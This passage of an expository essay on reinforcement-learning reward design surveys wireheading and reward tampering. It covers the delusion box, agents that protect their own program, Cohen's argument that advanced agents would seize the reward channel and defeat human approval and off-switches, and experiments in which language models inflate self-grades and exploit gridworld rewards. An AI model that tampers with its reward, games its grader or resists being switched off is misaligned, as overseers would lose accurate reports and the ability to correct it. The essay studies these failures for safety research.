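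*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some Markovian reward if and only if it consists of every policy that keeps to a fixed list of permitted actions for each state. For the pumps, both lists would have to include A and B, which permits all four policies. Similarly, no Markovian reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. All three moves would have to be on the list, so always playing rock would also be optimal.

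### Rewards with memory

The pump goal fails because the reward at night cannot depend on which pump ran by day. Adding the last pump used to the state fixes this. The controller then gets a reward of 1 whenever it runs the same pump as before, and 0 otherwise, including at the first step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always running A or always running B gives a discounted return of $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$, while switching every morning and evening gives 0.

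A *reward machine* does this in general. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives the definition:

$$\mathcal{R} = \langle U,\ u_0,\ \delta_u,\ \delta_r \rangle$$

$U$ is a finite set of states, and $u_0$ is the starting state. At each step the machine receives a list of the relevant facts that are true, such as "pump A ran". $\delta_u$ gives the next state and $\delta_r$ gives the reward, both based on the current state and these facts. This makes it a Mealy machine whose outputs are rewards. The machine for the pumps needs three states, for "no pump yet", "last pump A" and "last pump B".

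*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a reward machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so that standard learning algorithms work. The agent must see the machine's state or track it in its own memory. Otherwise, on some nights it may be unable to tell which pump is the right one.

Reward machines also have limits. In a mining task from the same paper, the agent earns 1 for bringing gold to market and 1.1 for platinum. An ordinary reward machine gives a fixed reward for each transition, so it cannot represent these prices if they fluctuate at random. The paper develops a version that can. A reward machine also has finitely many states, as a finite agent does, so it cannot reward a signal at every time step that is a perfect square.

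### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. The pump example doesn't refute it, because a reward can express the pumps' goal once the state includes more information. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines which preferences a Markov reward can represent when the designer ranks whole histories and random mixtures of them.

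Four of the conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ and $Y$ is at least as good as $Z$, then $X$ is at least as good as $Z$.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
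- Continuity: if $Y$ lies between $X$ and $Z$, some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good as $Y$.

Together they guarantee a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks the options. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, links preferences at different times. Let $t$ be a transition, meaning what happens in one step, and let $t \cdot X$ be that transition followed by the history $X$. For each $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $X$ and $Y$, the following two mixtures are equally good:

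$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot X) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,Y \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot Y) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,X$$

To see what this does, take the expected utility of each side, multiply by $1+\gamma(t)$ and rearrange:

$$u(t\cdot X) - \gamma(t)\,u(X) = u(t\cdot Y) - \gamma(t)\,u(Y)$$

The left side involves only $X$ and the right side only $Y$, so this quantity is the same whatever follows the transition. Call it $r(t)$. Then

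$$u(t\cdot X) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(X)$$

Applying this one step at a time turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards, where the discount may differ from one transition to another. Conversely, substituting any such sum into both sides of the axiom shows that it satisfies the axiom. By the theorem, therefore, a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference meets all five axioms.

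The pump goal violates the fifth axiom. By the last formula, running A rather than B at night changes the utility by $\gamma(t)$ times a fixed amount, where $t$ is what happened during the day. The owner wants this change to be an improvement after a day with A and a loss after a day with B, but it can't be both because $\gamma(t)$ is never negative. If each transition also records the previous pump, the night transition after a day with A differs from the one after a day with B, and the conflict disappears.

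The theorem supports the hypothesis only if real goals satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that expressing a goal as a Markov reward assumes the goal satisfies all five. This rules out goals with values that can't be measured on a common scale, or with outcomes that can't be ranked against each other.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that the goals of living things break two of the axioms. Its case against independence is the stronger. An animal may need to gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, a rich meadow offers 10 units of food at a risk of 15%, and a poor one offers 4 units at 5%. The poor meadow is better because the rich one exceeds the limit. Now suppose the animal stays at home, with no food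 and no risk, on half of its days. The rich meadow then gives an average of 5 units at 7.5%, and the poor one gives 2 units at 2.5%. Both are within the limit, so the rich meadow is better. Mixing the same third option into both choices has reversed the preference. Without days at home, the animal does best by choosing each meadow at random half the time, for an average of 7 units at exactly 10%. No expected reward can make this random choice strictly better than every fixed one. Several separate rewards can express goals that a single one can't, and Hamidi and Deacon favour keeping them separate.

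They argue against the completeness axiom on the grounds that evolution doesn't rank species that fill different niches, since grass is no better or worse than grasshoppers. They describe survival as a threshold that an organism either meets or doesn't. But a threshold gives a complete ranking with two levels, because completeness allows ties. To refute the axiom, they would need two outcomes that are not equal and neither of which is better than the other. It is also unclear whose preferences evolution's lack of a ranking is supposed to represent.

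*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on more practical grounds, arguing that nobody knows how to break a reward maximiser's value function into reusable parts for a problem as large as the video game *The Legend of Zelda*. It proposes dropping the reward function and planning directly with goals and constraints. This objection concerns reward as a planning tool, so it would hold even if every goal met the five axioms.

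Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, separate these two issues. They treat reward as a notation whose meaning is a ranking of policies. One can then ask what a notation is able to express, and also how easy it is to compute with. Two different reward functions can have the same meaning. For example, a designer might want to encourage a heating system by paying it 1 for every degree by which the house warms up. The system could then earn most by letting the house cool and heating it again, over and over. Charging it for cooling prevents this. The general rule is to give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the potentials are bounded, nearly everything cancels over a whole run:

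$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The value of every policy changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same and the agent gains nothing by cycling through the same states.

### Scoring whole histories

A utility function over whole histories can express goals that Markov reward cannot, because the history includes which pump ran when. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter build a version of AIXI that keeps its mixture of environments but maximises the expected value of any continuous utility function $u$ over histories, with or without rewards. For embedded agents, Orseau and Ring instead scored sequences of the agent's own contents.

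Continuity rules out cases like the button that gives utility $1 - 1/t$ for a first press at step $t$, for which no policy is optimal. A utility function is continuous if, for every infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among histories that share its first $n$ steps both approach its own utility as $n$ grows. The button example fails this condition at the history in which the agent never presses the button, which has utility 0. However large $n$ is, some history with the same first $n$ steps has utility close to 1.

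If the function is continuous and a sequence of policies converges, their values converge to the value of the limit policy. Every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. So if the values of a sequence of policies approach the supremum, the limit of a convergent subsequence attains it. For example, if the button's reward is discounted with $\gamma = 0.9$, a press at step $t$ is worth $0.9^{t-1}(1 - 1/t)$, which reaches its maximum of about 0.55 at step 4.

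Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. A score of 1 for using the same pump forever and 0 for anything else isn't continuous, since a single switch after a million years drops the score to 0. It still has optimal policies, which are always using pump A and always using pump B.

Histories that end are harder to score. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. If such a program gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 to the two possible next percepts, the missing probability is 0.5. This can be interpreted as a 0.5 probability that the agent dies, in which case the designer has to give a utility to each history that ends, as well as to each infinite one. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next and using the *Choquet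 integral*, which here amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation.

In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the payment arrives. Step $t$ has the weight $2^{-t}$. If an ending means death, with no further reward, the values are

$$V(\text{always }1) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} = 1, \qquad V(\text{always }2) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \tfrac23$$

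so the agent should play safe. Under the other interpretation, the worst that can follow an ending is a reward of 1 at every step, because 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. "Always 2" is then worth $4/3$, and the agent should take the risk. If the list of possible rewards also included 0, the value would drop back to $2/3$, even though the environment never pays 0.

The death interpretation is sensitive in a different way. Subtracting 3 from every reward would not change the agent's choice if the interaction never ended. Here, it makes "always 1" worth −2 and "always 2" worth −1/3, because death stops the losses. Agents with only negative rewards therefore seek death, unless the designer assigns a low enough utility to histories that end.

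Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They admit that ignorance by itself doesn't justify assuming the worst. They support the Choquet integral by showing that, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate its values from below, which isn't always possible for utilities under the death interpretation.

### A success criterion in a second system

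All these approaches start with a goal and address how an agent should pursue it. In *Formalising the intentional stance*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) instead start with a system's behaviour and ask which goals it fits. The *intentional stance* is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for explaining what a system does by attributing beliefs and goals to it.

They model the behaviour as a *transducer*, which gives an output with some probability, takes an input, and then becomes a new transducer that gives the probabilities for the remaining steps. This is a policy that updates as its history grows. They couple it to a second transducer, the *teleo-environment*, which takes the agent's actions and returns sensor values and a signal of either "success" or "nothing". The agent never receives this signal. Its policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success. The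 teleo-environment represents the beliefs and goals attributed to the agent, so it need not resemble the agent's real surroundings.

The second system can have a memory, so the goal for the two pumps is easy to handle. Let success occur with probability 3/4 at every step until the controller changes pumps, and never after that. A controller that always uses A, or always uses B, then eventually succeeds with probability 1. A controller that changes pumps on the first night has only two chances, so it succeeds with probability $1 - (1/4)^2 = 15/16$.

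The main theorem of McGregor and colleagues resembles Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for the situation in which it begins. Suppose a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, and the agent takes action $a$ and receives the sensor value $s$. The rest of the policy is optimal for the teleo-environment obtained by updating on $a$, on $s$ and on the assumption that success has *not* occurred (provided this outcome had a positive probability). If some other continuation did better there, switching to it only after that exchange would make success more likely overall, so the original policy would not have been optimal.

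The agent acts as if it has not succeeded, even though it may have. For example, a castaway who throws messages in bottles into the sea never learns whether anyone has found one. If someone has, nothing more needs to be done, so the castaway should plan as if no one has.

This can conflict with ordinary Bayesian updating. In an example from the same paper, each step succeeds with probability 3/4 as long as the agent outputs 0, but after the first success, further successes require it to output 1. An agent that always outputs 0 is certain to succeed at least once. After one step, someone who updates only on what the agent has seen assigns probability 3/4 to the rule having changed. On that belief, outputting 1 from then on would succeed with probability 15/16, and outputting 0 with probability 13/16. But switching would be a mistake, because it helps only if the agent has already succeeded.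 One can avoid the conflict by describing the goal with a teleo-environment that allows no success after the first. Every policy then has the same chance of success as before, and ordinary updating gives the right answer.

Behaviour therefore does not determine a unique goal. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment. In their construction, success occurs with probability 3/4 at each step as long as the agent does exactly what the policy prescribes, and becomes impossible after any deviation. The policy is certain to succeed eventually, and any other policy has some chance of failing. By this standard, a thermostat with crossed wires that heats only hot rooms is perfectly rational, given suitable beliefs and goals. Conversely, a teleo-environment in which success never occurs makes every policy optimal, as the commenter's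 utility function of 0 did.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, conclude that the result casts doubt on attempts to tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour. With unlimited memory, a policy that makes random choices is never the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, at least one of which performs just as well.

Limits on memory change this. Suppose a driver must leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but cannot remember having passed any. If he turns off at each exit with probability $p$, he succeeds with probability $(1-p)\,p$. This is highest at $p = 1/2$, so the only best policy without memory is to toss a fair coin at each exit. The Bellman-like result also fails for him. Once he has passed the first exit, the best policy is to turn off with certainty, but he can't switch to it at that point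 without remembering where he is.

An observer needs another assumption to narrow down the possible goals. One could assume that the agent's beliefs match its real surroundings, as methods for inferring rewards from behaviour usually do, but many rewards would still fit what it does. Xu and Hubinger's preference for simple descriptions would exclude a teleo-environment built to match a policy action by action, but it doesn't determine even a thermostat's goal. Each reading puts the thermostat in exactly one internal state, so they find a goal of reaching a certain reading as simple to describe as a goal of reaching a certain internal state.

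## Reward that arrives as an input

Suppose the owner of a thermostat pays it 1 for every step on which its sensor reads "hot", and nothing otherwise. As before, heating makes the room hot with probability 0.9, and the sensor is right 95% of the time, so heating leads to a "hot" reading with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

Suppose the thermostat controls a small heating element next to the sensor. Warming only the sensor guarantees a "hot" reading, whatever the room's temperature, so the policy that earns the most reward leaves the house cold. Any reward signal could have this weakness, because the reward is part of the percept, and in a reactive environment actions can change percepts.

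*Wireheading* is the usual name for obtaining reward by taking over the channel that delivers it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the word to experiments from the 1950s, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for food. The paper distinguishes wireheading from the wider problem of *reward hacking*, which includes exploiting a reward that measures the wrong thing. A thermostat that heats only the room containing its sensor exploits a poor choice of measurement, whereas one that heats the sensor directly corrupts the measurement, so moving the sensor to a better room would not help.

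Africa and Ting prove a simple general result. Call an action *task-focused* if it affects the percept only by changing the state of the world. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that task-focused actions never have an expected reward above some $r_{\text{task}} < 1$, and that a tampering action gives a reward of 1 in every state. An agent that always tampers gets the highest possible discounted sum of rewards, $1/(1-\gamma)$. A task-focused action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most that highest sum from the next step on. If $Q^*$ is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally, it follows that

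$$Q^*(s,\text{tamper}) - Q^*(s,\text{task}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

The result doesn't depend on the discount factor, so even an agent that counts only the next reward should tamper. But it does require that tampering is always available, always succeeds and carries no penalty. If the element next to the sensor worked only three times in four, and the remaining readings came from an unheated room, tampering would earn about 0.81 per step, and heating the room would earn more.

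### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked in 2011 which kinds of ideal agent would deceive themselves like this. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the world. In their diagram, the agent's action splits into two parts. One part goes to the inner environment, which is the world in the ordinary sense. The other part is a program $d_t$ for the box. The inner environment sends out an observation $o^e_t$, which passes through the box on its way to the agent, so that the agent receives

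$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the program returns its input unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other program, such as one that sets the reward to 1 and leaves everything else unchanged. The inner environment has no access to this program. The agent must learn that its actions have two parts, just as it learns anything else about its environment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classifies use of the box as tampering with the reward function's input, not the function itself.

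Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but differ in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises reward. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. By trying to use the box, it can expect at least $P$ per step, because it gets 1 if the box exists. Without trying, it can expect at most $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if not. Trying is therefore better once

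$$P > P\,r + (1-P), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With an accurate sensor, the thermostat from the coupled-machine example registers a hot room 9/17 of the time. For $r = 9/17$, the threshold is $17/25 = 0.68$. The agent switches to the box at this point at the latest, because the calculation assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing and that a world without a box might offer perfect reward. If the agent instead expects $r$ in a world without a box, whether or not it tries to use one, trying is worth $P + (1-P)\,r$, which is more than $r$ for any $P$ above 0.

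The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1, only once, when its observations show that it has reached some goal. Utility $k$ steps ahead has weight $2^{-k}$, so the agent prefers to reach the goal early. If faking the right observations takes $m$ steps and achieving the goal takes $n$, the agent uses the box whenever $P > 2^{m-n}$. For a goal that takes one step to fake and eleven to achieve, a probability of about one in a thousand is enough.

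The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a reward of 1 each time it predicts its next input correctly, so it programs the box to send the same input repeatedly. To do this, it only needs to learn that the box exists, and it makes fewer wrong predictions learning that than it would learning how the world behind the box works. The forecasters who made a bank run certain so that it would be easy to predict had a similar incentive, but they had to change the world to act on it.

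The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many candidate worlds as it can. Watching a sequence that it has programmed into the box doesn't help, because every world that contains a box remains possible however long it watches. Observations from the inner environment would rule out most of those worlds, so the agent has a reason to leave the box off. Ring and Orseau claim only that it will not use the box *consistently*, and their argument covers an agent that already knows the true environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

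They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Its resistance to the box isn't enough to support that conclusion. An agent that values only information has no reason to keep a house warm, and it might learn more by letting the pipes freeze. Curious agents can also be distracted. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which curious agents were given a television that showed noise and could change the channel. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some agents still ended up doing the task.

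### Agents that only want to survive

With the box permanently set to 1, a reinforcement-learning agent seems to have nothing left to do. This changes if the environment can overwrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau define a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 whenever its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. They argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like it, under these conditions:

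- The agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to return a reward of 0.
- The box can change the reward and still pass on everything else from the inner environment, including what the reward would have been.
- The agent already knows how the environment works.

While the original program runs, it keeps the reward at 1, because anything less would not be optimal. Once the simpleton runs, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also weigh the future the same way, so they make the same choices. The temperature of the house matters to the agent only if it threatens the chip that stores its program.

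Ring and Orseau think the result holds more generally, but it depends on what can replace the program. If the replacement might also leave the box at 1, the rewards would continue, so a reinforcement-learning agent would have no reason to resist, while a survival agent still would. Ring and Orseau also assume, without proof, that an agent that has to learn about its environment would come to behave the same way.

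The need to survive makes an agent cautious about learning. Once the agent considers it likely enough that an action would delete its program for a step, it never tries that action again, so it never finds out if it was wrong. The goal-seeking agent might first try to make it safe to use the box by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because to predict perfectly it must replace all its inputs, and then it cannot detect threats. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, since the simpleton would learn nothing, but survival alone does not achieve its goal.

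### An argument that advanced agents would intervene

A delusion box makes tampering easy by design. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable enough agent would find its own way to tamper. Cohen describes their thought experiment in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic display shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and a program reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

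The display is always right, so the designers no longer have to worry about measuring the wrong thing. But the agent has to learn whether its reward comes from the number on the display or the number the camera sees. Its experience fits both hypotheses because the two numbers have been the same at every step so far.

The argument has six premises, which Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends one by one:

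1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent outperforming a human therapist, for example, unless it can form hypotheses about the source of a patient's depression. Since people can think of the camera hypothesis, the agent will too.
2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
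3. The agent does not start with a large bias against the camera hypothesis. Cohen concedes that an agent that has only ever played chess might have one, since "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a description of the computer that records the wins. But an agent that works in the real world has to model physical objects such as computers and cameras anyway.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs little, whichever of them is true. The agent could hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.
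5. If no theoretical argument can rule out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four premises imply that the agent carries out the test. The result favours the camera hypothesis, because the reward does come through the camera. From then on, the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees. People would take the card away, so an agent that plans far ahead also gains by stopping them, and the last two premises imply that it probably can. Cohen concludes that such an agent would cause everyone to die. This conclusion requires an assumption beyond the six premises, that the agent will keep finding it worthwhile to make its reward slightly more secure even when people already have little chance of interfering.

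How cheap the test is depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose it earns $r$ per step by improving the world, gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $p$, and loses one step's reward if the card doesn't work. If the card does work, it earns 1 per step for ever. The test is worthwhile if

$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma} + (1-p)\,\frac{\gamma\,r}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{r\,(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma r}$$

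For $r = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a probability of 1.5% is enough. An agent that counts only the next reward ($\gamma = 0$) needs a probability of 60%.

Cohen therefore regards short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the problem. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier paper by Cohen and colleagues, develops this idea with an agent that plans only to the end of the current episode and spends that episode sealed in a room with its human operator. A theoretical argument can then rule out the possibility that the agent gains reward by influencing the outside world, so the fifth premise fails as well. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually collects about as much reward as the human would, or more. Other designs, such as agents that are deliberately pessimistic about what they do not know, avoid the second premise.

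Cohen argues that some more familiar safeguards do not affect the argument. If a person has to approve every action, the agent needs a plan whose steps all look harmless, but it already needed such a plan to avoid being noticed. An off-switch fails if the agent has set up a program that continues the plan after the agent is switched off. Cohen assigns a probability to each way humanity might escape, deliberately erring on the optimistic side, and still arrives at a 39% chance of catastrophe. These figures are personal judgements. The argument itself depends on whether real agents choose their actions in order to get reward.

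### Whether trained agents seek reward

AIXI seeks reward by definition, but critics reply that most trained systems work differently. In a *policy-gradient* method, the reward appears in the rule for training the policy and need not appear anywhere in the policy itself. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

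Here $b$ is a running average of past rewards, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which the action $a$ becomes more likely after the history $h$. The action becomes more likely next time if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below.

Critics argue that reward shapes a policy without becoming its aim. If a thermostat earned its rewards by heating cold rooms, training may have given it only a tendency to heat cold rooms. Training does not reinforce an action that the thermostat never tries, however much reward the action would bring. A more capable version might understand that it could warm its own sensor and still not do it, because it wants warm rooms. It might even avoid warming the sensor because the resulting updates would weaken its tendency to heat rooms. Training favours policies that earn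 a lot of reward, but this doesn't settle whether a policy aims at reward, because a policy that wants warm rooms and one that wants "hot" readings earn the same as long as nobody can tamper with the sensor.

Cohen's reply concerns agents that must do well in unfamiliar situations. An agent might, for example, be given a series of new video games and play each one 50 times. In its first attempts at a game, it has to work out what the game rewards, and then do more of that. Cohen argues that this is deliberately optimising reward, and that an agent that found this strategy useful in games would at least consider it elsewhere.

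The critics also point out that people learn from rewards in the brain, yet most do not make those rewards their main aim. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners. For example, they feel attracted to others before any experience could have rewarded that attraction, which means many human goals must be innate. A system trained only by reward would have no innate goals to compete with reward.

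The video game example shows that a capable agent must use reward as evidence of success, but not what the agent would do if reward and success no longer matched. Someone who watches the score to learn an unfamiliar game may want to win and have no interest in editing the score.

An experiment could distinguish the two views by training an agent with no chance to tamper, then letting it choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. If agents reliably chose the reward across many kinds of task, that would support Cohen's view. Continued tampering by an agent that had stumbled on it during training would be much weaker evidence, because the update rule would reinforce tampering whatever the agent wants. Language models are harder to test because they have usually been trained on text about reward-seeking AI before they receive any reward. Also,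 when one writes that it wants a high reward, it may only mean that it wants to do well.

Metoyer mentions a fairly close experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models in environments with rewards that were easy to game and found that the models could go on to tamper with their own reward. The tampering was a new behaviour, so direct reinforcement doesn't explain it. But the earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour, which may have taught the models to take shortcuts rather than to value reward.

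### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested their result on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure, scored the summaries by comparing them with reference summaries. Africa and Ting trained the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was the true score. In the "honest" condition, the model also gave itself a grade between 0 and 1, but the reward was still the true score. In the "self-grade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

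On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed around 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average true score:

| Task | Grade is the reward | Grade is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
| Film reviews | about 0.20 | near zero or negative |

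The "honest" condition shows how much a model overrates itself when it gains nothing by doing so. On summaries, the link to reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the scale rather than from overconfidence, since a good summary can get a low ROUGE score if it uses different words from the reference.

Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat the task and the grade as two separate sources of reward. But in the self-grade condition, right answers earned no reward, so the grade was the only source. A simpler explanation is that nothing in this training pushed the model's arithmetic accuracy down.

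The experiment confirms that a learner finds the highest reward when it can write the reward value itself. It does not test whether the learner would give up a rewarded task to tamper, since the task here was not rewarded. It also can't settle what the models' goals are. Training directly rewarded giving a high grade, so both sides of the dispute would predict that behavior.

### The safety gridworlds with language models

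In *Tomato Watering*, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, so it can earn reward either by watering them or by using a bucket that makes them all look watered. This is one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. Each has an observed reward, and several also have a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these environments into text and gave them to four language models without any training on the tasks. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

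| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Highest possible (approximate) | 55 | 15 |

Three of the four models received observations that showed more watered tomatoes than there were. Çağatan and Zhao consider the large gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The gaps do not show intent, and a model trying to maximise the observed reward should have come much closer to 55. In another environment, which tests whether an agent tries to avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch for an object to collect. A bad score can also result from this kind of mistake.

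Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) directly on the observed reward. They left out *Tomato Watering*, so the results concern badly chosen rewards rather than tampering with observations. In a boat race that rewards crossing arrows in the right direction, models of every size learned to go back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. The 7B and 14B models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, when completing laps would have scored about 50. Before training, the models had scored badly on both measures, with no such gap.

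None of the remedies Çağatan and Zhao tried removed the problem. They gave credit for single steps, prompted the model to explore, showed it ten past steps instead of two, and added a bonus for varied output, which had no effect when small and made the output incoherent when large. They attribute the failure to the models' competence. A model that can already read the map heads straight for the nearest reward, and training reinforces this behavior before the model has tried a full lap. This fits the critics' account of reinforcement, in which training can strengthen only what the agent does, but it is not reassuring, because the trained models still did the wrong thing.

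### A capped reward

If tampering could bring only a small, fixed amount of reward, one might expect it to do little harm. Metoyer's study, from November 2026, tests this with a *homeostatic* reward, which pays an agent for satisfying needs, as eating satisfies hunger. The agent has three needs $h_k$ between 0 and 1, for seeing new places, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The total drive is $D = \sum_k h_k^2$, and the reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly everything cancels, as it did with potentials:

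$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(D_t - D_{t+1}\big) = D_0 - D_T \;\leq\; D_0 = 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

No behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from this signal, and discounting does not change the limit. The agent also gets up to 1 for completing its task, and less the longer it takes. In *DoorKey*, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In *KeyCorridor*, it must use a key to get to a ball. For the tampering runs, Metoyer changed an action that normally does nothing so that it reset all three needs to 0.

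The agents learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method, for two million steps. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales the updates in each batch. The table shows how many of 20 runs learned the task in each setting:

| Task and setting | Reset action available | No reset action |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, normalised | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey, slow-growing needs, not normalised | 0 | 20 |
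| DoorKey, fast-growing needs, normalised | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey, fast-growing needs, not normalised | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow-growing needs, normalised | 0 | 20 |

These agents tampered even though it was not the best policy. An episode in which the agent does not complete the task can earn at most 0.75, but on each of 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, Metoyer found a way to earn at least 1.46 by completing it. The best way found included taking the reset action once or twice. The trained agents earned only about 0.7, and this poor reward sets the experiment apart from the delusion box and from Africa and Ting's lemma.

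Metoyer also cautions against saying that the agents *learned* to tamper, because their choices among the seven actions remained close to random. They took the reset action on 6 to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, while an agent choosing uniformly at random would take it on 14%. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%.

Metoyer's explanation, which the study does not test, is that a nearly random agent already collects almost all of the capped reward. An agent that chose evenly among its actions would press the reset action about 91 times in 640 steps, which would keep its needs low throughout. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then make the rare reward for reaching the goal hard to learn from. An accessible reward channel is dangerous even if the critics are right about trained agents' goals, because the reset action stopped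 these agents from learning the task even though they did not maximise reward.

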